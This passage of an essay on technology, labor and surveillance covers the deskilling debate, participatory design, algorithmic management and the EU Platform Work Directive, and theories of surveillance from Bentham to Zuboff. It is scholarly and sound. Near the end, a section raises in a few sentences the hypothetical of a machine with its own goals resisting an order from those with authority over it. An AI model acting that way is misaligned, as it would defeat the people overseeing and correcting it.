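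Noble had better evidence from what managers did after they bought the new machines. Machinists can write the programs for numerically controlled machines, as Braverman acknowledged. He attributed the split between programmer and operator to Babbage's point that dividing a job lets an employer pay less for the parts that need less skill. At its plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, General Electric experimented for several years with letting operators run a section of numerically controlled machines without a foreman. Noble reported that the work went well and concluded that managers ended the experiment because they feared losing control. If he was right, the company gave up some efficiency to keep its authority, which an employer interested only in cost would not have done. But this evidence comes from one plant, and its managers might have given a different account.

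MIT denied Noble tenure, and he accused it of doing so because of his left-wing views. He later said that his first book got him hired there and that *Forces of Production* got him fired.

### Who had the machines in 1983

Fallows praised Noble's history in a September 1984 review but doubted that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers. A reader named B. Kuttner, the president of Computer Tool and Die Systems in Ann Arbor, soon objected to the thesis itself, writing that Noble had chosen the wrong industry. Firms that make tools and dies were "capitalism in the very small", he said, since nine in ten had fewer than fifty employees and more than half had fewer than ten. Citing an estimate by the machine builders' trade association, he added that about 90 percent of all numerically controlled machines were in job shops, which make parts to order in small batches.

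Kuttner also explained that a small shop would want numerical control for batches of about 50 to 2,000 parts. For a very large batch it pays to build a special machine that makes nothing else, and for a very small one it pays to have a skilled person do the work by hand. In Kuttner's experience, the switch to numerical control succeeded only when an experienced machinist was in charge of it, and that machinist now planned the cutting as well as doing it. He called this "the opposite of deskilling (from bee to architect)", alluding to Marx's remark that even the worst architect differs from the best bee in imagining the building before raising it. Kuttner conceded that aerospace companies had separated programming from cutting, as Noble described.

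Fallows replied with a 1983 survey by the trade magazine *American Machinist*, which found that plants with more than one hundred employees had 60 percent of the numerically controlled machines. Smaller plants therefore had at most 40 percent, so Kuttner's figure of 90 percent for firms with fewer than fifty employees cannot be right. Fallows suggested that one source of the confusion was that a large General Motors factory may contain several job shops.

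But the same survey supports Noble less than it seems to. Large plants also had 60 percent of all machine tools, so by 1983 numerical control was no more concentrated in them than machine tools in general, though it may have been in the 1950s. Fallows noted that the smallest shops were increasing their share. Neither figure shows who wrote the programs, which is what the two men disagreed about.

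In *Technology and Productivity*, Downs (1981), a machinist, drew on his own experience and on conversations with machinists in St. Louis to describe how numerically controlled machines changed the skill each job required. Tool and die makers needed less skill than before because the new machines required simpler devices for holding the metal. People who set up the machines perhaps needed less too. Operators needed more, because the machines went wrong so often that companies trained only very skilled people to run them. At McDonnell-Douglas, the national leader in numerical control, inspectors still checked every part.

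Downs still thought the machines had weakened workers. Once a company had its programs, it could run the machines for months without the programmers, so a programmers' strike would hurt the programmers long before it hurt the company. He also wrote that an employer could train replacement operators in a few days, which is hard to reconcile with his remark about very skilled operators. His evidence about small shops is more convincing. Large manufacturers were closing unionized machine shops and sending work that did not suit numerical control to small firms without unions. One such firm, Parts Fabricators, had its employees work ten hours a day on old machines, some dating from the First World War, and hired more than 360 people in 1978 to fill 60 jobs. Its employees, who had lost no skill to a computer, had little power because they had no union and their employer had to compete with the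 new machines.

### Whether work lost skill

Studies of individual factories could not show whether work as a whole was losing skill, because a researcher who chose shops known for deskilling would find it there. In *The Deskilling Controversy*, Attewell (1987) criticized the deskilling thesis on theoretical, empirical and methodological grounds. He focused especially on computerized clerical work, one of the areas where the thesis's supporters expected the decline in skill to be clearest.

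Other researchers studied the whole American workforce. The sociologist Kenneth Spenner reviewed their studies in 1988, and Adler (2004), in *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production*, reports that "a modest upgrading trend is the almost universal conclusion". None of the studies with an independent measure of skill found an overall loss of skill. Adler supports this with the changing mix of occupations, shown below as percentages of the American workforce. The figures for 2000 are partly Adler's own estimates.

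| Occupation | 1900 | 1970 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| Clerical | 3 | 18 | 16 |
| Craft workers and foremen | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| Machine operatives and laborers outside farming | 26 | 23 | 12 |
| Farmers and farm laborers | 38 | 3 | 4 |

The share of American 17-year-olds who had finished high school also rose, from 6 percent in 1900 to 57 percent in 1950 and more than 80 percent by the end of the century.

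Braverman had anticipated such figures and advised readers to ignore them. He argued that farmers had many skills that statisticians did not count, and that the statistics rated factory operatives as semi-skilled merely because they worked with machines. He thought education served partly to keep unemployed young people off the streets, and that many jobs made little use of what people learned in school. Adler grants that all of this contains some truth. But employers continued to pay educated workers considerably more even as the number of such workers grew, which would be strange if the jobs did not use their education.

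The table supports Braverman more than Adler allows. Between 1900 and 1970, the period Braverman could know about, the share of operatives and laborers hardly changed. Most of the apparent gain in skill came from people leaving farms, many of them for offices, so the gain depends on how much skill farmers had and how much clerks needed. The share of operatives and laborers fell steeply after 1970, so Braverman's description of the past may have been more accurate than his forecast.

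Even a clear rise in average skill would not show what machines do to a particular job. A factory can take all the planning away from its machinists and still raise its average by hiring enough engineers. Spenner's review included only one study of technology's effect on skill that measured technology. It covered 2,662 jobs, but only 228 of them had the same worker before and after a change of machine. Those workers reported more skill and influence. However, an employer is more likely to replace a worker when a new machine makes the job easier, so the study may have missed the people whose jobs had lost the most skill.

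Adler and Borys (1994), in *A Portrait of the Relationship between Mechanization and Work*, tried to improve on earlier studies by using 1980 census data covering 20.3 million people in American manufacturing. They measured mechanization by the value of equipment per worker and took the demands of each occupation from a government dictionary of jobs. More mechanized industries required more of some abilities and less of others. When Adler and Borys weighted each ability by how much it raised wages, after allowing for other influences on pay, they found that more mechanized industries required slightly more skill overall. The study compares different industries in a single year, so it cannot show that an industry gains skill when it buys machines. Wages are also a disputed measure of skill, because Braverman's supporters think they reflect bargaining power as well as ability.

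Labor scholars responded to the evidence by changing their claim. Chris Smith and Paul Thompson wrote in 1999, in a passage Adler quotes, that their theory is "not dependent on deskilling or Taylorism". It holds only that competition forces employers to keep reorganizing work, and that employers and workers will fight over how it is done. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* maintains that Braverman rejected a simple story of ever more menial jobs. Sallaz (2014), in *Labor and Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, adds that Braverman overlooked how hard it is to standardize services, and that governments can protect people from the labor market.

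The revised theory fits the facts because it rules out so little. It allows skill to rise, fall or stay level, and there will nearly always have been some disagreement over skill. Adler finds it odd for Marxists to suppose that workers kept winning the fight over skill for a century under capitalism. His own answer, set out earlier in Adler (1990), *Marx, Machines, and Skill*, is that Marx can be read as expecting industry to need more capable workers in the long run, with deskilling as a local and temporary setback.

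Adler also thinks that autonomy is the wrong measure of skill, because it is based on the independent craftsman of the past and doesn't account for how much modern work depends on cooperation. That may be reasonable for a study of skill, but it doesn't settle who has power at work. A nurse or a programmer may know far more than a nineteenth-century weaver and still have an employer who sets the pace and records every task. Finding that work has become more skilled therefore refutes the deskilling thesis but not the claim that managers have gained control.

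### Automating and informating

Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School, who later wrote about companies' collection of personal data, distinguished automating from informating in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). A company automates when it uses a machine to do what a person did, faster and more consistently. But a computerized machine also produces a record of what it does. A sensor that controls when a valve closes can show people how hot the liquid was and how often the valve has closed that day. Zuboff called this informating, and she thought companies could use it much more than they did.

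Shoshana Zuboff studied pulp and paper mills where operators had judged the pulp by its look, smell and feel. After computers arrived, the operators sat in a control room and watched numbers on screens. Their old skill had lost most of its value, as Braverman would have predicted. But they now had to work out from the numbers what was happening inside equipment they no longer touched, which required more abstract understanding. At one mill, managers gave operators running figures on the cost of their work, and the operators found ways to save money, which made some managers uneasy because that had been their job.

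Operators who can see the data and are allowed to act on it take over some of the planning that Taylor had moved to the office, but when only managers see the data, they can use it to check on the operators. Zuboff found that managers often chose to protect their authority. Her distinction explains why studies of skill and studies of control can reach different results about the same machine, though she studied only a few workplaces and could not show how common either choice was.

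### Unions that designed their own systems

If managers could choose a design that suited them, workers might choose a different one. Wiener had suggested something similar to the American auto workers' union in 1949, but Norwegian metalworkers were among the first to try it. Their adviser was Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had helped create Simula, the first object-oriented programming language. Companies used Simula to model how work flows through a factory, and Nygaard realized that it would help managers tighten their control of the workers there.

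From 1971 Nygaard worked with the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union. The researchers first planned to write reports, but soon decided that reports would change little. From then on, they counted something as a result only if it helped union members do something themselves. Local groups studied the computer systems in their own plants, wrote down what they wanted from them and negotiated with management. This work led to agreements that gave workers the right to information about new systems in language they could understand, and the right to elect shop stewards who specialized in computers. Norway's unions and employers signed a national agreement of this kind in 1975.

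Such an agreement lets workers object to a system that a supplier has already designed. The UTOPIA project, which began in 1981, went further by involving workers in the design. Swedish and Danish researchers worked with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union on software for laying out newspaper pages. The typographers could not say in the abstract what they wanted from a computer, and the researchers did not know the trade. So they built mock-ups from plywood, paper and slide projectors, and the typographers used them to pretend to lay out a page. When something got in the way, everyone could see it and change it. Designers around the world now use this method, often for employers and without any union involved.

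The project did more to advance its method than to help the typographers. Its system never succeeded commercially, and some years later journalists and designers were laying out pages on ordinary desktop computers. The project had tried to improve typographers' tools while newspapers were finding that they no longer needed typographers. It also depended on strong unions, public money and laws that favored participation, which few other countries had.

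In Britain, workers at Lucas Aerospace asked for a say in what the company made as well as how. Military contracts accounted for about half of its business, and it was cutting jobs. Shop stewards from its factories had formed a joint committee, whose leading members included Mike Cooley, a design engineer. The stewards sent their members questionnaires asking what skills and machines each site had and what useful things it could make with them. The Lucas Plan of 1976 proposed about 150 products, including kidney machines, heat pumps, and a vehicle that could run on both roads and rails. Some of the devices, like record-playback, would have relied on a worker's skill instead of replacing it. They would have copied the worker's hand movements at a distance, in places such as a fire or the seabed.

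The company rejected the plan and dismissed Cooley in 1981. His book *Architect or Bee?* took its title from the same passage in Marx that Kuttner used. The plan is good evidence that shop-floor workers could do the kind of thinking Taylor reserved for an office. It is also evidence that this ability gave them no power to carry out their ideas, because the company still decided what to make.

### Algorithmic management

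Software now does much of what Taylor's planning office did. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines algorithmic management as software that fully or partly automates the tasks of human managers. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers and found that 90 percent of the American managers worked for firms with at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79 percent, and Japan's figure was 40 percent.

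These numbers include programs that draw up work schedules, whether or not they use AI, so they are less dramatic than they sound. Tools that evaluate people were much rarer outside the United States, at 35 percent in the four European countries and 11 percent in Japan. American firms also stand out for how many tools they combine. The survey covered fifteen kinds, including tracking workers' location and analyzing the tone of their calls, and more than three-quarters of the American managers reported at least ten.

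Sixty percent of managers in the OECD's survey thought the software had improved their decisions, partly because it gave them more information and autonomy. Braverman would have expected roughly that answer from managers. Yet nearly two-thirds of those who used the tools had at least one worry about them. The most common, at 28 percent, was that it was unclear who was responsible for a wrong decision, and 27 percent said they could not follow the software's reasoning. Managers may also be losing conception, the planning of work, to software. Anderson, Ling and Brophy (2026), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on Braverman, describe a study of what happens in Japanese food factories when AI software takes over production planning. Like the Irvine group's first survey of city halls, the OECD's survey covered only managers, so it cannot show what workers have lost or gained.

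People who find work through apps deal with this software most directly. An app can assign a delivery rider's next order, set the pay and close the account, though cycling through traffic takes as much skill as ever. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even because of illness or a strike. A rule that treats all absences alike penalizes strikers, whether or not anyone designed it to. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) recounts the case and cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing.

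The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, addresses several of the powers that labor scholars described. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers what their automated systems monitor and which factors count most in decisions. They may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or use data to predict who will join a union or a strike.

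Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* ("only four countries complied by the deadline"). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and a few, such as Sweden and Bulgaria, had adopted parts of the directive. As of 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, among them Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. Unions fear some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing labor laws, Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine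 gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take late countries to court, where they may face fines.

Some regulators have already acted, as when the Dutch authorities fined Uber 825 million euros in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems. Under the directive, only a human may suspend or dismiss a platform worker. A person who approves hundreds of the software's recommendations a day would technically comply with that rule but change very little. To prevent this, the directive requires platforms to employ enough trained overseers with the authority to overrule the software, and protects them from dismissal for doing so. These protections apply only to platforms, so they do not cover most of the ordinary firms in the OECD's survey.

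## Surveillance studies on records, visibility and sorting

The Platform Work Directive requires companies to tell workers what their automated systems monitor. Americans began to demand similar disclosure about government files in the 1960s, after a group of economists asked the federal government to pool its statistics.

### The National Data Center

In April 1965 a committee led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles reported that 20 federal agencies held more than 600 major data sets, on about 100 million punched cards and 30,000 computer tapes. The public had paid for this information, but researchers could hardly find out what existed. The committee proposed a national data center to preserve the data and make it available. *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus, 2013) traces the quarrel that followed.

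Edgar Dunn, whom the Bureau of the Budget hired to study the proposal, thought that matching the tapes mattered more than storing them together. To find out whether schooling raises income, for example, a researcher has to match a file on people's incomes with a file on their schooling, person by person. Each record therefore needs a name or number, at least until the matching is complete. An official could use the same name or number to gather everything about one person.

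Cornelius Gallagher, a congressman from New Jersey, held hearings on the plan in July 1966. Its supporters could not explain to him how the center would differ from a system for compiling dossiers. Gallagher accepted that nobody intended to compile any, but he worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into" after years of pressure to add more information. *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and the Daughters of the American Revolution all objected to it.

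Opponents disagreed about whom to fear. A canon at Washington Cathedral asked what would happen if a tyrant gained power over the files, though he thought the country should proceed cautiously. The writer Vance Packard guessed that an American Big Brother would be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency". Both were thinking about the people who would run the computer. Müller notes that the ethical concerns of the 1960s, such as privacy and the power that comes with access to information, were older than computers.

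Dunn told colleagues that he did not have "the foggiest idea what kicked it off", and later called his neglect of privacy "a gigantic oversight". Yet the center's supporters had a reasonable case, because a statistical system produces totals for groups, whereas an intelligence system is useful only if it identifies individuals. In 1967 the Budget Bureau offered to store records on only a sample of people, which would have been enough to study schooling and income but not to look up most citizens, but the offer came too late. In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the center, and by 1970 officials had stopped working on it.

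Federal agencies still had their files. A 1966 Senate survey had found that they held more than three billion records on individuals, and *Look* magazine argued in 1968 that if agencies could match one another's data, they already had a data center in practice.

### What Westin and Baker did not find

Alan Westin, a professor of public law at Columbia University, and the sociologist Michael Baker investigated how computers affected record-keeping. For *Databanks in a Free Society* (1972), their team visited 55 of the most advanced computer users in the United States, including the FBI's crime information center, the Kansas City police, the Bank of America and the Mormon church. More than 1,500 organizations also answered a mail survey.

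Many commentators had warned that computers would lead organizations to collect more intrusive information, merge separate files, and share them with outsiders who had not received them before. According to Westin's summary in the magazine Computers and Automation (1973), the overwhelming majority of the 55 organizations had not yet done any of this. They mostly kept the rules they had used for paper files, and they still kept their most sensitive information on paper. The move to computers had not changed who had a right to inspect and challenge their own files.

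Westin and Baker blamed the exaggerated fears on writers who had not looked at the systems and on managers who boasted about them. They thought the exaggeration was dangerous, because people who believe they have already lost their privacy may stop defending it.

The team had chosen advanced organizations, where any changes should have appeared first, so the study is good evidence that computers did not by themselves destroy privacy. However, the researchers relied partly on what organizations reported about themselves. The findings are also less reassuring about the future, because the researchers expected sharing between computers to become easier and cheaper, and police and credit networks had already grown. They thought computers had reinforced the power of large organizations at a time when many Americans no longer trusted them.

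### Fair information practices

In 1972 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare appointed a committee on computerized records, whose members included Joseph Weizenbaum. Most members felt no urgency at first but changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses. Their report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), concluded that computerized records were gaining influence over people's lives faster than people were gaining any influence over the records.

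The committee proposed five principles of fair information practice. No organization may keep a secret system of personal records. People must be able to find out what their records contain and how the organization uses them, correct mistakes, and stop anyone from using the information for another purpose without their consent. The organization must make sure the data are reliable enough for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

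The committee wanted these rules to cover every automated personal data system, public or private, with criminal penalties for violations. Congress passed a narrower law, the Privacy Act of 1974, which applied mainly to federal agencies and did not cover most companies.

None of the five principles limits how much an organization may record. A government could announce that it keeps a file on everyone's political opinions, let people correct errors in their files, and use the information only for its declared purpose of choosing whom to promote. It would have followed the principles and still gained great power over its citizens. The American sociologist James Rule later similarly objected that such rules make surveillance fairer without stopping its growth.

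### Rule's measures of surveillance capacity

Rule had already worked out a way to measure that growth. His *Private Lives and Public Surveillance* (1973) compared three British systems (police records, vehicle and driver licensing, and National Insurance) with two American ones (consumer credit reporting and the BankAmericard credit card). He measured them against an imagined "total surveillance society" in which one system records everything people do and can act at once on any disobedience. Lyon, in *The Electronic Eye* (1994), notes that Rule took this idea from George Orwell and thought only limited capacity kept real societies from matching it.

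Rule measured capacity by the size of the files, their centralization, the speed at which information moves, and the number of points of contact between the system and the people it records. Suppose a court in Leeds bans a man from driving, and a constable later stops him in Bristol. The Leeds file must include the ban, and the constable must be able to consult it from Bristol. If the answer takes three days to arrive by post, the man will be gone. Points of contact matter because the file is useless unless a constable stops his car.

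By these measures, the National Data Center was less threatening than its opponents believed. It would have increased centralization and perhaps speed, but it would have had few points of contact with the public because its planners did not want it to collect information from people directly. A credit card company, by contrast, had contact with customers whenever they used their cards in a shop, and could refuse them on the spot.

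None of the five systems came close to total surveillance, though Rule expected their capacities to grow. He thought the public was partly responsible, because people wanted loans and benefits that no organization would give to strangers without records. His measures describe how much a system can do, but not how it changes the people it watches. Four later ideas explain that effect differently.

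### The panopticon

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher, published his plan for a prison called the Panopticon in 1791. Guards in a central lodge could see into every cell, but blinds and lighting kept the prisoners from seeing the guards. According to Lyon, Bentham took the idea from his brother's workshop in Russia and hoped to make money from the prison as its first director. The politician Edmund Burke saw the plans and said, "There's the spider in the web!" Apparently nobody built a prison exactly to Bentham's design.

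Michel Foucault made Jeremy Bentham's plan for a panopticon prison famous in *Discipline and Punish* (1975). Prisoners who cannot tell when a guard is looking have to behave as if one always is, and in time they supervise themselves. A few guards can then manage hundreds of prisoners, as Ashby's law would suggest. Foucault thought that schools, factories and hospitals had adopted the same principle.

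A delivery driver works under similar conditions. The Nation's *These Workers Have a New Demand* describes a United Parcel Service (UPS) driver with more than 15 years on the job whose truck had become full of sensors. The sensors reported his location and when he opened the bulkhead door, backed up, braked, idled or buckled his seat belt. A driver like him does not know whether a manager will look at today's data, so he has reason to buckle up at every stop.

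The comparison with Bentham's prison is imperfect, since the sensors record constantly and the driver is unsure only whether anyone will read the results. The panopticon also works only if he knows about the sensors and fears what the company may do, so a driver with a strong union behind him may not change his behavior.

### Dataveillance

A company can also learn a great deal from the driver's data without changing how he behaves. The Australian information systems scholar Roger Clarke says on his *Dataveillance and Information Privacy Home-Page* that he coined the word "dataveillance", for monitoring people through their records, in 1986 and analyzed the idea in a 1988 article. However, the *Oxford English Dictionary* lists two earlier uses of the word.

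Clarke (1994), in *Dataveillance*, distinguishes personal dataveillance, which follows someone already under suspicion, from mass dataveillance, which searches a whole population for people worth suspecting. A manager who checks where a driver was at noon because a customer complained is using personal dataveillance. Michigan Public (2014) reported that UPS sent each truck's data to Paramus, New Jersey, at the end of the day, where computers processed it with data from trucks all over the country. If the company searched all those records for drivers who idle too long, that would be mass dataveillance, and it would work even if the drivers did not know about it.

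Clarke thought that the expense of surveillance had protected most people from it in the past. Following one person takes several officers, so only a few governments, such as East Germany's, had watched large numbers of their citizens. Computers removed that limit. Clarke also warned that companies would export the techniques democracies were developing to governments with fewer restraints.

His main example was Australia, his own country. In 1985 the government proposed a national identity card with a single number for dealing with many organizations. Public protest defeated it after two and a half years of argument. The government then obtained broader powers over tax file numbers by promising that only the tax office would use the numbers. Within a year it had added other uses, and in 1990 it proposed using the numbers across the entire welfare sector. Opponents had defeated a visible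 proposal, as Gallagher had in America, but had much less success against a series of small ones.

Australia's Robodebt welfare program was a later and expensive failure. Between 2015 and 2019 it compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with their annual income at the tax office, often assuming that they had earned that income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and nothing for the other 13 would have an annual income of $26,000, or an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The person therefore appeared to have hidden $1,000 a fortnight while unemployed and on benefits. The government sent demands to hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing and had to find old payslips to prove it. It eventually conceded that averaging income in this way was unlawful.

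### The panoptic sort

Oscar Gandy, an American communication scholar, was more concerned with what organizations do after collecting such data. In *The Panoptic Sort* (1993), he described how companies and governments identify people, classify them, and assess how much each class is worth to them. He compared this process to triage, in which medical staff decide whom to treat first.

A computer at the delivery company could identify the driver by his truck, group him with drivers on similar routes, and rank him against them. Managers might then give him worse routes because of his rank, even if he had broken no rule. The company can also sort the people along his route. In 2016 Bloomberg found that Amazon's same-day delivery left out many mainly Black neighborhoods in several American cities. In Boston, it excluded Roxbury but served the areas around it. Amazon replied that it had not considered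 race and had chosen areas by factors such as the number of subscribers and the distance to its warehouses. It then promised to extend the service.

If Amazon's account is correct, Roxbury's residents had done nothing to lose the service, and nobody at the company needed to wish them harm. Correcting their own records would not have helped, because the company was judging their neighborhood. Lyon adds that businesses usually watch consumers to attract them, while people too poor to buy much are more likely to face surveillance that punishes or excludes them. Databases hold records on both groups, but a welfare recipient who receives a false demand for money has far more to lose than a consumer who receives unwanted advertising.

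### Capture

In *Surveillance and capture* (1994), Philip Agre argues that the image of a hidden watcher does not fit how most computer systems work. He traces that image to people's experience with secret police and contrasts it with "capture", which means reorganizing an activity so that computers can track it as it happens.

Agre described capture as a cycle. An analyst studies an activity, divides it into basic units, and works out rules, much like a grammar, for how those units can follow one another. An organization makes people follow these rules and installs equipment that records each unit. It can then use the records to revise the activity.

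Before UPS put sensors in its trucks, it had 340 prescribed methods derived from time-and-motion studies. Drivers also carry a handheld computer, and they have to scan each parcel and choose a code for what happened to it. A driver who leaves a parcel with a neighbor needs a code for that, or he has to describe it as something else. The company has changed the job by making drivers act in ways that the computer can record, whether or not anyone inspects the records.

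The company can then use the data to change the job again. According to Michigan Public, UPS analysts found that opening the truck's door with a key slowed drivers down, so the company gave them a push-button fob to wear on a belt loop. Saving one minute per driver per day was worth $14.5 million a year. A driver might well prefer the fob, so capture can benefit the worker too. But the analysts made the decision, as Frederick Taylor's planning office would have done. Agre (2001) later presented capture as an account of the traditional methods of systems analysis, which suggests that designers practice it without wanting to spy.

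These differences affect which remedies work. The principles of fair information practice would let the driver see his data and correct a false record of idling, which would help against careless dataveillance. But telling him exactly what the sensors record could make the panopticon more effective, because he would know what to be careful about. To limit capture, he would need a say in the design of the job, as the typographers had in the UTOPIA project.

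### No single watcher

In *The Surveillant Assemblage* (2000), the Canadian sociologists Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson argued that surveillance usually has no single center, and that Foucault and Orwell had both given scholars the wrong picture of it. Many organizations collect data for their own reasons, and others later combine parts of those data into what they called a "data double", a profile that stands in for the person.

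UPS knows where the driver's truck went, his phone company knows where he went after work, and his bank knows what he bought. None of them set out to watch his whole life, but an insurer or a detective who obtains all three sets of records can reconstruct a good deal of it. Abolishing one of these organizations would accomplish little, because the others would still have their records. The American government's files likewise survived the defeat of the National Data Center because they were held by separate agencies.

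Haggerty and Ericson also argued that surveillance now reaches powerful people who used to escape it. This is partly true, since investigators can read a chief executive's email, but the driver still cannot look up his supervisor's movements the way his supervisor can look up his. A scattered system can also become centralized, as in Xinjiang, where a police platform brings many separate sources together under one authority. Rule's measure of centralization describes that case better than a model of surveillance without a center.

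### Surveillance capitalism

Shoshana Zuboff, who had studied computers in paper mills in the 1980s, argued in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that technology companies treat people's experience as free raw material. In her account, they use some of the resulting data to improve their services and the rest, which she called "behavioral surplus", to predict what people will do. They then sell these predictions to advertisers and other businesses. *Beyond case studies* (Rabb and Ozkan, 2024) summarizes her thesis as the claim that surveillance is the new dominant logic of capital accumulation in the digital economy.

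Google's advertising business shows why predictions are worth money. Advertisers pay when a user clicks, so Google's expected income from showing an advertisement is the price per click multiplied by the chance of a click. An advertisement priced at $2 per click with a 1 percent chance of a click earns an average of 2 cents per showing, while one priced at $1 with a 4 percent chance earns 4 cents. A company that knows more about its users can estimate these chances more accurately, so it has a reason to keep collecting data about them.

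Zuboff thought companies would move from predicting behavior to shaping it, because predictions are most reliable when the company can make them come true. Her examples included the phone game *Pokémon Go*, which led players to businesses that had paid for visitors.

The writer Evgeny Morozov replied in *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019) that Zuboff had mistaken ordinary capitalism for something new. He argued that companies seek profit and market power by whatever means they have, and that data collection is only one of them. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow complained in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff believed the companies' own advertising about how well they can influence people. He thought their power came mainly from monopoly and wanted governments to break them up. An essay on the website non.copyriot calls surveillance "the wrong word and the wrong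 concept" for present-day power and favors Agre's idea of capture.

An experiment on Facebook gives some idea of how far a company can shape behavior. On the day of the 2010 American congressional elections, Robert Bond and colleagues showed tens of millions of users a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who said they had voted. Public voting records showed that these users were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than a small control group that saw no message. Doctorow can fairly say that this is a long way from mind control, but a close election may be decided by fewer votes than that, and very few organizations could send such a message to so many people at once. The experiment therefore supports Doctorow's worry about monopoly and some of Zuboff's worries about influence.

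### Whether being watched changes behavior

Foucault's theory predicts that people who learn of surveillance will become more cautious. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney tested this using Edward Snowden's revelations in June 2013 of how extensively the US National Security Agency monitored the internet. For *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney collected monthly view counts for 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose the subjects from a list of keywords the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media.

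Penney used an interrupted time series, fitting one trend to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, then checking for a sudden change between them. Views had been rising and were at about 3 million a month just before the disclosures. Within two months they fell by more than a quarter, to about 2.2 million, and they did not return to their earlier growth during the study. Penney found no comparable drop in views of articles on less sensitive subjects.

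People were apparently avoiding lawful reading, which is the kind of self-restraint Foucault described. But everyone heard about Snowden at the same time, so Penney had no comparison group of readers who hadn't. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have temporarily raised interest in terrorism, making the later fall in page views look larger. His study counts page views, so it cannot show how many people stayed away or why.

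Experiments can avoid these problems by deciding at random who is watched. David Yokum and colleagues (2019) did this with more than 2,000 police officers in Washington, D.C., giving body cameras to some of them. The cameras had no detectable effect on how often officers used force or received civilian complaints. Unlike Bentham's prisoner, the officers may have expected that few people would see the recordings, or that their superiors would do little about them.

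Eric Piza and colleagues (2019) combined 76 evaluations of security cameras in public places and found about 13 percent less crime in areas with cameras than in comparison areas, with the largest reductions in car parks. Cameras worked better when someone actively monitored them. Monitoring at work seems to have a weaker effect. Rudolf Siegel and colleagues (2022) combined studies of electronic monitoring and found almost no relation to performance (a correlation of −0.01), while monitored employees reported slightly more stress (a correlation of 0.11). These averages could hide large effects in particular jobs, and a delivery driver may respond differently from an office worker.

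The most relevant evidence on political control comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues compared local governments' purchases of facial recognition with reports of protests. They found that officials bought more of it after local unrest, so a simple comparison would have been misleading because the places with the most cameras also had the most reason to protest. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to demonstrate but not whether they have grievances. Good protest weather led to fewer additional protests where police had bought more facial recognition. The researchers could not tell whether people stayed home out of fear or the police had already identified and stopped them, but either would reduce street protests.

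## Whether these traditions also feared machines escaping control

Anyone who says that the older critics of computers put power first assumes that they mostly saw machines as instruments that somebody uses. The Chinese officials who bought facial recognition after local protests, for example, apparently got what they wanted from it. But some of the best-known books on technology from those critics' decades argue that owners and rulers have lost control of technology along with everyone else.

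These books often treat three different claims as one. The first is that a machine can have its own goals and pursue them even when everyone with authority over it wants something else. The second is that nobody controls the system, because each participant, including those at the top, has to go along with what the others do. The railway timetables of 1914 are an example, on one reading of how the First World War began. The third is that somebody could change the system but benefits from it and blames the machine for the results. An order from the top would help to tell these apart. It would end a system that rulers were using as an excuse, but it would have little effect on a system that nobody controls, and a machine with its own goals would resist it.

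### Ellul and the one best method

Jacques Ellul, a French historian of law and lay theologian, made the most uncompromising case that nobody is in control. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he used "technique" to mean all the rational methods that people adopt for their efficiency, in advertising and police work as much as in engineering. He thought it was useless to blame capitalism for the modern world, which he believed the machine had created.

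Ellul argued that when one method measurably outperforms the others, nobody really chooses it, because a factory that keeps a slower process loses its customers and a general who keeps a weaker weapon loses the war. New methods also combine with old ones and create problems that call for further methods, so technique grows without anyone planning the whole. Ellul applied this to the police, who need to know what everybody is doing to be sure of catching criminals. Increasingly efficient policing therefore leads to the supervision of an entire nation, and he insisted that this can happen without any party or government wanting it.

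Ellul's later book *The Technological System* says that technology "maps its own route" and argues that the technological system lacks feedback. A feedback mechanism like the one on Wiener's gun corrects its own error, but a city with too much traffic tends to build another road, which treats the symptom with more of the same technology.

Ellul's argument is hard to reconcile with cases in which people refuse a technology. In 1978 Austrians narrowly voted against switching on a completed nuclear power station, and it never opened. Ellul could reply that such refusals are rare. A more serious problem is that the "best" method depends on what people measure. American steamboat owners thought thin boilers were efficient until Congress made them count the deaths. Whoever decides what to measure has power over the result, even if everyone then follows the numbers.

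### Mumford's missing king

Lewis Mumford, an American historian of cities and technology, used the word "megamachine" for a machine whose parts are people. In *The Myth of the Machine*, Mumford (1967) traced it to ancient Egypt and Mesopotamia, where kings who claimed divine authority organized huge workforces to build monuments and canals. The kings were clearly in charge of this ancient version.

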